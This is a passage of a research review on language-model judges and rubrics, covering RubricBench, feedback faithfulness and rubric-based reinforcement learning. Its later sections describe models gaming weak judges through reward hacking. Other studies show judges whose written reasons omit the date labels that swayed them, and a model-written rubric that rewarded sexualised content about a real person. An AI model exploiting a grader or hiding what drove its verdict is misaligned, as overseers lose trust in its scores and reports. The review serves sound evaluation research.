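The recovery rates also depend on which model matches the criteria. In *From Structure to Validity*, criteria from a single generator covered 57 percent of the experts' criteria when DeepSeek did the matching and 44 percent when Llama did.

A missing criterion can change which answer wins. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries (requests to one kind of database) into queries for MongoDB, a different kind, and to "handle all the cases". No short program can do that, so the human rubric required the answer to say so, define which queries it would support and write code for those. The model's rubric required the code to handle all cases and to use particular programming tools that the user hadn't mentioned. An honest answer that covered a limited set of queries won under the human rubric, but a partial converter that claimed to handle everything won under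 the model's.

Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human criteria favoured an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's criteria favoured one that assumed 3 percent and calculated the total. The human rubric is more debatable here, since some users would rather have an estimate with a stated assumption. The annotators' criteria include decisions about what a user should want, which a model cannot infer with certainty from the task.

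The gap was largest for safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3 percent of the safety pairs when it used its own criteria and on 91.3 percent when it used the human-written ones. When a user requested sexualised content about a real person, a model's rubric required the answer to include all the requested details, while the human rubric required a refusal.

### Judges that name a failure and then ignore it

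Even with human-written criteria, the most accurate judge was wrong on almost 15 percent of the pairs. Some pairs have no clear winner, but in others the judge applied the rubric badly. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B anyway because it explained the problem better. Another rubric required the name of a real professional American football quarterback. The judge wrote that both answers failed, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria, as if this requirement counted no more than the others.

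Sometimes the two answers tied on the rubric. In one case, both answers to a question about drinking water met every criterion, so the judge added its own criterion about healthy habits and used it to pick a winner.

The written verdicts let a reader see these contradictions. Without a rubric, the preference for B's better explanation might have looked reasonable. The contradictions are possible because the judge both assesses the criteria and picks the winner. If software combines the verdicts, as in Autorubric, the judge can't overlook a failure it has recorded. The rubric's author then has to decide in advance which failures are decisive and how to handle ties.

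### Why the gap may be smaller on ordinary work

Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which surface features mislead, so their gap of about 27 points may not hold for ordinary work. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on three broader collections of answer pairs. It was right 87.0 percent of the time without a rubric, so even perfect criteria could add only 13 points.

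The model's own rubrics lowered that figure to 78.5 percent, although in the same study they raised it from 55.2 to 59.0 percent on RubricBench. This may be because the judge's overall impression is usually right on ordinary pairs, and a mediocre checklist distracts from it. The same checklist may still help on pairs chosen to make that impression misleading.

The small benefit on RubricBench isn't robust either. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5 points from its own rubrics, while Sun and colleagues, with a different set-up, found that it lost 4.3.

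### Models applying their own criteria

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, February 2026) tested whether a model applies its own criteria more consistently than someone else's, using a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria for four kinds of text: chatbot answers, dialogue replies, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The models then scored texts by those criteria and by the criteria people had written for the same collections.

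The models usually proposed five to eight criteria per collection, such as coherence and relevance. Between 60 and 100 percent of GPT-4o's distinct criteria corresponded to a human one, a much better match than in RubricBench. But the tasks differ, and it is easier to guess that people want coherent summaries than that a particular request is impossible.

To measure consistency, the researchers compared each model's scores with and without graded examples in the prompt. With the models' own criteria, the average correlation between the two sets of scores, over all models and collections, was 0.71, and the scores were identical 69 percent of the time. With the human criteria, the figures were 0.76 and 71 percent. The researchers' tables therefore don't support their conclusion that models apply their own criteria more consistently than human ones.

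In the paper, scores based on the human criteria and without graded examples had correlations with people's scores of 0.77 to 0.81 for dialogue, but −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. The paper reports no such correlations for the models' own criteria, so it can't show whether those criteria measure quality better or worse than the human ones.

Siro and colleagues also had all five models apply criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama. On dialogue replies, the models' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.39 to 0.81 depending on the criterion. On biomedical summaries, it never exceeded 0.18, even for accuracy. A model may therefore interpret a rubric differently from the model that wrote it, especially in specialist fields. Nearly uniform scores may also have lowered some of these alphas.

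### Learning criteria from human preferences

Sun and colleagues' method, Support Vector Rubrics, came closest to matching human rubrics. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria, then picks six for each task instead of writing a new rubric. It picks them before the judge sees any answers.

A model builds the bank by comparing pairs of answers with known human preferences and proposing criteria that tell them apart. The software then finds the pairs that the current criteria get wrong or get right by only a small margin. For those pairs, the model writes new criteria, along with plausible but slightly worse answers that the criteria should detect. The bank is final after three rounds.

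The judge compares two answers, A and B, on each chosen criterion. The difference is 1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does and 0 if they do equally well, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever answer the judge prefers on that criterion. Then:

A's lead = sum of (relevance to the task × weight × difference)

Suppose A explains the Moon's phases correctly but dryly, while B is charming but wrongly attributes them to the Earth's shadow. The two criteria, correct cause and friendly tone, each have a relevance of 0.5. If their weights are 3 and 0.4, A's lead is 0.5 × 3 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 1.625. With equal weights, the lead would be 0.

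With this method, gpt-oss-120b was right on 82.8 percent of RubricBench, compared with 59.0 percent with its own rubrics and 83.1 percent with the human ones. Other judges using the same bank were right on 77.4 to 82.4 percent. When the researchers weighted the six criteria equally, accuracy dropped to 64.3 percent, so the list of criteria without the weights leaves out much of what decides the outcome. In *From Structure to Validity*, changing how the scores were combined made little difference, but none of the weights it tested had been learned from people's preferences.

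The method needs no human rubrics, but it was trained on 36,591 human preferences from HelpSteer3, which is also the source of some RubricBench pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test, which should prevent simple memorisation. The method could still have learned the habits of HelpSteer3's annotators, which would help it less on other collections. On the three broader collections, it scored 87.2 percent, almost the same as the score without a rubric.

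The learned and human criteria were equally accurate overall, but on 26.8 percent of the RubricBench pairs only one of them was right. In one pair, the user wanted a self-introduction polished. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while a human criterion required the revised text itself. The learned criteria did worse on safety, at 83.8 percent compared with 92.5 percent for the human criteria.

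### Revising rubrics without preference data

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses no human data. Its method starts with an empty rubric and tests each proposed criterion on model-written answers. Suppose the proposed criterion is that an explanation of the Moon should include an analogy. The model writes an explanation with an analogy, then removes the analogy. The edited version may be worse only because the removal left a gap in the text, so the model also writes the best explanation it can without an analogy, then adds one. The method keeps the criterion only if a model prefers the version with the analogy in both comparisons.

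The researchers tested this idea by adding a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics. On RubricBench's rubrics, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite identified the better rubric 36 percent of the time when it compared the rubrics' text and 77 percent of the time when it compared answers written to fit them.

Judges using the finished rubrics were right 79.24 percent of the time on average across nine sets of answer pairs, compared with 71.07 percent for judges using rubrics written in one go. The paper doesn't report the method's overall accuracy on RubricBench. The method's main risk is that which criteria are kept depends on the model's preferences. If the model wrongly prefers longer answers, criteria that make answers longer will pass the test.

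*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that compares answers from a strong model and a weak one. The method writes five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria the strong model meets most often relative to the weak one. It then looks for gaps in that rubric. In one step, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, another model looks for what that answer still lacks, and the method turns those omissions into new criteria. Finally, it removes criteria that favour the weak model or that an evasive answer could meet.

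The researchers scored answers from eight models with Rubricon's rubrics and with expert ones. Across four benchmarks, the two resulting rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the method by Shen and colleagues, which is still far from reproducing the experts' rankings. On RubricBench, Rubricon was right on 59.8 percent of pairs, even with nearly equal scores excluded.

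| Method | Human data used | RubricBench | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Vector Rubrics | 36,591 preferences | 82.8% | 87.2% on broader sets, 87.0% with no rubric |
| Rubrics on Trial | None | – | 79.24% on nine sets, 71.07% for direct writing |
| Rubricon | Experts' reasoning or sample answers on two benchmarks | 59.8% | Correlation of 0.428 with expert rankings |

On RubricBench, only the method that learned from tens of thousands of human preferences came close to the human rubrics. This suggests that models mainly lack knowledge of what people want in these awkward cases, which rewriting alone doesn't supply. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review and improve the rubrics their method produces.

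### Guidance instead of a rubric

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Rubrics* that a list of criteria is the wrong format for knowledge of how to judge answers. Each criterion in a list usually applies to every answer, independently of the others. Good judging may depend on conditional rules, such as checking the facts first for one kind of question and the instructions first for another, or on comparing two answers directly.

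The Eval-Skill method produces one guide for each domain, such as maths or safety. The guide has a procedure for comparing answers and principles for particular situations. A model drafts several procedures from 100 cases with known correct choices, tries them on those cases and keeps the best. It then adds principles and tests again. The finished guide goes into the judge's prompt for every task in the domain, so the judge doesn't need a new rubric for each task.

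The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, one of the broader collections:

| Judge | No guidance | Its own rubrics | Simple guide | Eval-Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.04% | 50.63% | 62.92% | 70.48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.27% | 68.69% | 84.91% | 86.78% |

For DeepSeek, most of the gain came from having any guide at all. The elaborate search mattered more for the weaker judge.

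Yue and colleagues also had DeepSeek classify cases where Qwen3-8B chose wrongly using its own rubric. The most common problems were missing criteria, at 34.2 percent, and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid, at 24.1 percent. Telling the judge to treat the rubric as a rough guide didn't solve these problems.

The comparison somewhat favours the guides, because they draw on 100 labelled cases per domain and the rubrics draw on none. Those cases also come from the same collection as the test, so the guides may reflect how answers in that collection are labelled. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on safety rose from 69.62 to 93.33 percent, perhaps partly because the guides indicated when the labels favour a refusal. Support Vector Rubrics shows that rubric criteria can also improve greatly when they come from human preferences.

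A guide also makes the output harder to check, because a judge that follows it chooses an answer without giving a verdict on each criterion. A rubric may still be better for a writer who wants to know which requirement their work missed.

### People revise their criteria while grading

In a 2024 user study, *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues had people develop criteria with a language model, using an interface called EvalGen. People revised their criteria as they graded. In Siro and colleagues' summary, the main finding was that criteria often emerge as people look at the outputs. Shankar's team called this "criteria drift".

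In the Moon task, for example, a teacher may not think of a criterion about the Earth's shadow until a few pupils have made a mistake about it. The teacher may think of another after reading the lamp-and-ball demonstration, much as Sadler's markers recognised qualities that nobody had listed.

A rubric fixed before anyone sees the answers will probably leave something out. But changing it halfway through makes early and late scores incomparable, and someone who has seen the answers can, even unintentionally, write criteria that favour one of them. RubricBench's annotators avoided favouring an answer in this way by writing their criteria without seeing the answers.

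A practical compromise is to draft the rubric, grade a sample of answers that won't count, revise the criteria and then freeze them. If a later answer reveals a serious gap, the author can issue a new version and have everything regraded, which is much cheaper with a model as judge than with a panel of experts. Some training systems keep changing the rubric as the model being trained improves.

Drift in an expert's standards also affects tests of the judge. If those standards shifted between the first and the hundredth answer, some of the judge's apparent errors on the early answers may be due to that shift. The expert could regrade the first few answers at the end to show how many.

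## Studies of whether the written feedback is accurate and useful

A judge's written feedback can be true or false, it may or may not state what determined the score, and it may or may not help the writer improve. Each of these needs its own test:

| Question | How researchers test it |
|---|---|
| Is the feedback true of the work? | Check its quotations against the text, or compare it with an expert's reasons |
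| Does it state what determined the score? | Change the work, the criterion or an irrelevant detail, and grade again |
| Does it help someone improve the work? | Have a writer revise from it, and grade the new version |

Persuasive feedback can fail all three tests. Suppose a judge gives the shadow answer 2 points out of 9 and writes, "This is a lively explanation, but it runs well over the word limit. Cutting the repetition would fix that." The answer has only 79 words, so the feedback is false. If the judge marked it down because the prompt included a note that a child wrote it, the feedback also gives the wrong reason for the score. Following the advice wouldn't help either, because a shorter version would still contain the error about the Earth's shadow. A reader who didn't count the words might be convinced anyway, so people's preference for Prometheus's feedback over GPT-4's doesn't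 show that Prometheus's feedback would pass any of these tests.

### Whether judges and clinicians give the same reasons

A model judge and an expert can agree on a verdict for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, had three models judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important. In 8,725 cases, the judge and the clinicians both called the answer incomplete. They identified the same omission in 24.6 percent of these cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2 percent and entirely different ones in 30.2 percent.

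One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician's criticism was that it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked advice on when to stop and on conditions that make lifting unsafe. The judge's feedback may well have been true, but a writer who followed it would still have left out the clinician's warning. Every short answer omits something, so feedback that points out a real omission is useful only if the omission matters.

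These judges were poor at separating complete from incomplete answers, scoring between 0.49 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so some of the shared verdicts were probably luck. Most of them also worked from a general scale, and a rubric that mentioned falling weights would have shown them what to look for. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also compared the reasons. On the larger set of answers, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying physicians' criteria.

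### Requiring quotations and matching human grades

A judge that must quote the work gives readers something to check. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combine this requirement with a fixed checklist and an adjustment to human grades. Their method, RULERS, works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, with rules about the evidence each item needs. The checklist then stays the same for every piece of work, so the judge can't reinterpret the rubric each time.
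2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text. Software checks the evidence against the rules and averages the items into a score for each quality, such as organisation.
3. A statistical model learns from up to 200 human-graded examples how to combine these scores into one. It then matches their distribution to people's. If people gave top marks to 10 percent of the examples, a new piece of work needs to score about as well as the judge's top 10 percent to get top marks.

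Hong and colleagues tested four judges on four sets of human-graded texts. In 14 of the 16 combinations, RULERS agreed with people more closely than four simpler methods did, as measured by quadratic-weighted kappa. But unlike RULERS, the simpler methods had not been adjusted using the human grades, so the researchers gave them the same adjustment in a further test with GPT-4o-mini. On student essays, agreement was 0.458 when the judge just gave an overall score, 0.541 with the adjustment and 0.708 with RULERS. On summaries, an adjusted checklist method reached 0.389, about the same as RULERS at 0.398. With only 100 human-graded examples, the checklist method was slightly higher, at 0.368 compared with 0.339.

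They also removed one part of RULERS at a time:

| Version | Student essays | Summaries | Essays by English learners | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| No fixed checklist | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| No quoted evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| No matching to the human distribution | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |

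Removing the evidence lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, but the standard errors are about as large, so chance could explain the drops. The stronger reason to include quotations is that readers can check them. Software can confirm only that the quoted words appear in the work, not that they support the judge's feedback, and a quotation can't prove that something is missing.

The adjustment makes the final score harder to trace. The statistical model uses squares and products of the quality scores, so a reader can't get the total by adding up the checklist. The feedback could all be accurate and still not explain why an essay got a 4 instead of a 3. The method is also less flexible than a plain rubric, because a new kind of task may need its own set of human grades (Hong and colleagues tested sets of 50 to 200).

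### Whether the stated reason determined the verdict

Researchers can test a stated reason for a score by fixing the fault described in the feedback and having the judge grade the work again. If an answer lost 3 points, according to the feedback, because it never mentions the Moon's orbit, adding an accurate account of the orbit should earn those points. If it doesn't, the feedback was incomplete.

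Another approach is to change something irrelevant and see whether the feedback mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two answers and give a short reason. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose an answer when it was labelled 2025 rather than 1950, and how often the judge's reasons mentioned the date.

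| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: date mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points when the date labels changed, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Accurate explanations wouldn't mention it every time, because many verdicts stayed the same when the labels changed. But GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned a label that changed a large share of its choices. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when judging factual answers and were still swayed by it, so mentioning an influence doesn't remove it. A judge might reasonably prefer a recent factual answer, but it should then give recency as a reason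 in its feedback. The test used older models and 100 pairs from each collection.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge changes its verdict when the answer or the criterion is reversed. For 493 medical criteria, they had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7 percent of the pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, it changed its verdict in 16.8 percent of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2 percent for answers by Llama. If a verdict stays the same when the evidence is reversed, feedback that cites the evidence can't fully explain the verdict.

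Some of these failures may come from the test itself. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the answers and reversed the criteria. The researchers describe only a qualitative check of the results. Reversing a criterion also doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions the Moon's orbit fails both "says that the Moon orbits the Earth" and "says that the Moon does not orbit the Earth".

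A judge can also name a real failure and then ignore it, as some did on RubricBench.

### Feedback before or after the verdict

A language model writes its output in order, so its feedback can influence the verdict only if the feedback comes first. Even then, the verdict may depend on something the feedback doesn't mention.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared both orders. They trained two small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge's verdicts on rubric criteria as the reward. The judge wrote its feedback before the verdict, after it or not at all. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on four tests. Feedback after the verdict gave the best result, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. These are the average scores, from 0 to 1, over both trained models and all four tests:

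| Judge during training | Feedback first | No feedback | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 |

Almost all of the benefit of putting the verdict before the feedback comes from the weaker judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write inaccurate feedback and then follow it to a wrong verdict. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both the judge and the model being trained, putting the verdict first improved results on three tests by at most 0.009 and worsened them on the fourth by 0.035.

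Zhang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the verdicts, taking the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct, and used GPT-OSS-120B to check whether each piece of feedback supported its verdict. Putting the verdict first gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, but it also made the judges more lenient than putting the feedback first. With the verdict first, the feedback supported the verdict more often in seven of the eight settings. This is weak evidence that the feedback gives the real reason for the verdict, because a judge that has already output "met" can produce a justification that had no part in its decision.

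A third option is to collect the evidence first and forbid the judge to change it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared this with two other prompts, using five small open models as judges. In one test, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, first with false labels about what kind of system wrote each one and then with the labels corrected. In another, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

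| Prompt | Verdicts that changed when the labels did | Shift towards the padded summary, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | 76–85% | 4–11 |
| The same, with four named criteria | 76–82% | 9–14 |
| Quotations first, then scores based only on them | 5–22% | 0–2 |

Naming criteria without requiring evidence didn't help, and it made the judges more responsive to padding. The paper describes the second prompt as making the judge reason through the criteria before deciding, but in the printed prompt, the verdict comes before the explanation, so this prompt may not be a fair test of writing the feedback first.

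Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed a lot when the labels changed but the verdict didn't. Their figures, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, are hard to interpret because their formula would normally score two unrelated texts at about 0.5. The results for changed verdicts are clearer, although the paper gives no confidence intervals.

### Whether better judges give more useful feedback

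More accurate verdicts don't always make a judge more useful. Zhang and colleagues compared met-or-not-met verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Training on the scores produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of the 8 where GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Yet scoring made that judge less accurate in all four of its settings, and in most cases its written feedback supported its scores less often than its binary verdicts. Scores probably help because they produce fewer ties, so training can distinguish between more answers. The accuracy figures are not fully comparable, because a score that is one point off gets 90 percent credit while a wrong binary verdict gets none.

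Grading all the criteria in one call also lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and it did not help training, producing the better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons. With the weaker judge, the feedback also supported the verdicts much less often.

To test the feedback, the researchers had two models answer 400 questions and revise each answer once. The judge read the answer and the rubric, then chose one to three general types of improvement from a list of eight, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. In a separate call without the rubric, the judge turned these into concrete feedback. The model that revised the answer didn't see the rubric either.

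Revision raised the average score in all eight combinations of judge, writer and subject, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B helped more than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B every time. Qwen's scores also worked better in all 12 comparisons where the judges scored unfinished answers to decide which ones a model should continue.

Two judges are too few to establish a general rule, and the study didn't measure the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts. Qwen may also have known more about the subjects and supplied missing facts in its feedback, which could improve the revisions even if its verdicts were inaccurate. The researchers compared the revisions only with the first answers, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

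### Rewriting an agent's instructions

Feedback can also improve the instructions given to the model being graded. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers. Autorubric graded the reviews on ten criteria, and another model rewrote Llama's instructions once, based on the criteria the reviews had failed.

| Instructions | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4-mini as judge |
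|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | – |
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Rewritten once from the feedback | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The rewritten instructions scored higher than the vague line with both judges, by 0.38 with Gemini but only 0.16 with GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini had also supplied the feedback, so the new instructions may have suited how Gemini applies the criteria. However, GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written reviews, which may partly explain the difference. With Gemini as judge, the confidence intervals for the rewritten and expert instructions overlap.

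Both judges used the rubric that had guided the rewriting. The experiment shows that feedback can help an agent meet a list of criteria, but not that scientists would find the reviews better. It also doesn't separate the effect of the judge's explanations from that of the list of failed criteria, which alone might have produced the same instructions. Some factual errors remained after the rewrite.

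### When fixing the stated problem isn't enough

Feedback can correctly name a cause of failure, yet a writer who fixes that problem can still fail. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of decisions made by fixed rules. In one example, a family is refused public housing because it has too many assets and owns a suitable home, but the explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused because it still owns the home.

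Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of why an applicant was refused. Of the 17,859 that fully stated at least one true reason, 37 percent mentioned only facts that the applicant could change in any way and still be refused. Judges that checked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge detected the problem when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would reverse the refusal.

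Feedback on a single fault can fall short when a rubric has several gates, which are criteria an answer must meet to pass. If an explanation of the Moon's phases must both avoid the shadow theory and stay under 120 words, an answer that breaks both rules will still fail after fixing only one. A rubric that adds up points usually gives some credit for that fix. In the study, asking for every rule behind a refusal helped the open models that had room to improve. A judge that explains its verdict on each criterion already does something similar.

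### How human reviewers used feedback

The largest test with people took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the conference's 44,831 peer reviews were randomly selected for feedback from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system checked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. These checks are close to a short rubric, but the system gave no scores, and reviewers could ignore the feedback.

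Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. The first figure excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the effect. Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, according to an estimate made with a language model.

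In a study by Thakkar and colleagues, two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so the result doesn't show how often reviews improve among all reviewers who receive advice. The revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, which may have influenced the preferences.

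The random assignment gives more reliable evidence of smaller effects. Authors' replies to reviewers selected for feedback were 6 percent longer, and those reviewers' own responses were 5.5 percent longer. Acceptance rates did not change significantly.

The system rarely flagged reviewers' misunderstandings of a paper, because each flag required certainty and a quotation from the paper that proved the mistake. Nearly half of its suggestions were to make concerns about methods more specific. Requiring a quotation reduced the risk of false corrections, but probably also left some real misunderstandings uncorrected.

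## Training experiments in which a model is optimised against a rubric

Rewriting an agent's instructions once using a judge's feedback is a mild form of optimisation. Reinforcement learning uses a judge's scores to update the model itself, usually over several hundred steps, without ever including the rubric in the model's input.

Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same task, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each against the rubric. That score is the answer's reward. The method then compares the answers with each other:

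push on an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive push more likely and those with a negative push less likely. Suppose a model writes four Moon explanations that all deserve 2 points out of 9, but the judge wrongly gives one 3 extra points for describing the changing view of the lit half. That answer gets a push of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The pushes would be the same if the mistake were worth only 1 point, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. A small judging error can therefore determine what the model learns from answers that are otherwise scored equally.

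Training against a rubric is a harder test of the judge than a benchmark is. If the judge wrongly credits one answer in fifty on a benchmark, the average score barely changes. In training, the model learns to write more answers like that one, so a rare error can become common. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is supposed to measure doesn't.

### Early gains from rubric rewards

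Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported an early positive result in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical tasks and, separately, on about 20,000 science tasks. Other models wrote a rubric for each task from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7 percent higher. Both gains are relative, not in percentage points.

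In that version, the judge read all the criteria but returned a single score. Adding up separate verdicts worked slightly less well.

A smaller experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, shows where the gains came from:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
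| Model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Using a reference answer alone produced a gain of 7.8 points, compared with 12 for the best version. Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones here, unlike on RubricBench, where the models writing the rubrics saw only the task.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained models may have partly learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

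### What a weak judge rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by grading the trained model with judges that were not used to train it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science tasks, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 82.9 percent of medical verdicts and 75.8 percent of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1 percent in both domains.

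Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They measured how many of these new passes the panel rejected:

wrongly credited share = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

| Tasks | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
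| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the model's newly credited criteria. This share excludes criteria the model already met, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of all its credited criteria were wrong. The rejected share rose similarly for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The gap between the two judges would have looked much smaller on an ordinary test. Measured against medical experts' verdicts on other answers, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and the strong one 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so their verdicts can't be treated as the truth either.

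Scores on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as judge, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those would have had no reason to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training that doesn't require another judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely the model was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when it saw the rubric, scoring 0.75 on the medical tasks. Training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38 when it couldn't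 see the rubric.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The researchers used a model to classify 53,447 wrong credits into three main types. Applied to the Moon task, they could look like this:

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Says that the Moon orbits the Earth and that this changes our view of its lit half | "The Moon goes around the Earth every month." |
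| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | States that sunlight always lights half the Moon | "At full Moon, we see the whole sunlit side." |
| Topic matched instead of claim | 29.4% | Says that the phases come from our changing view of the lit half | "The phases depend on the Sun, the Earth and the Moon." |

In one case of the first type, the judge passed an answer that gave several relevant examples, although the criterion required an explanation of at least three. The grading prompt had told the judge to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. Splitting compound criteria would address only the first type.

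In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much the credit an answer receives depends on whether it contains the required content. They took 1,000 answers credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0 percent of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8 percent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it.

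### When a better judge isn't enough

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical tasks under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it compared the same answers without the rubric.

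The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

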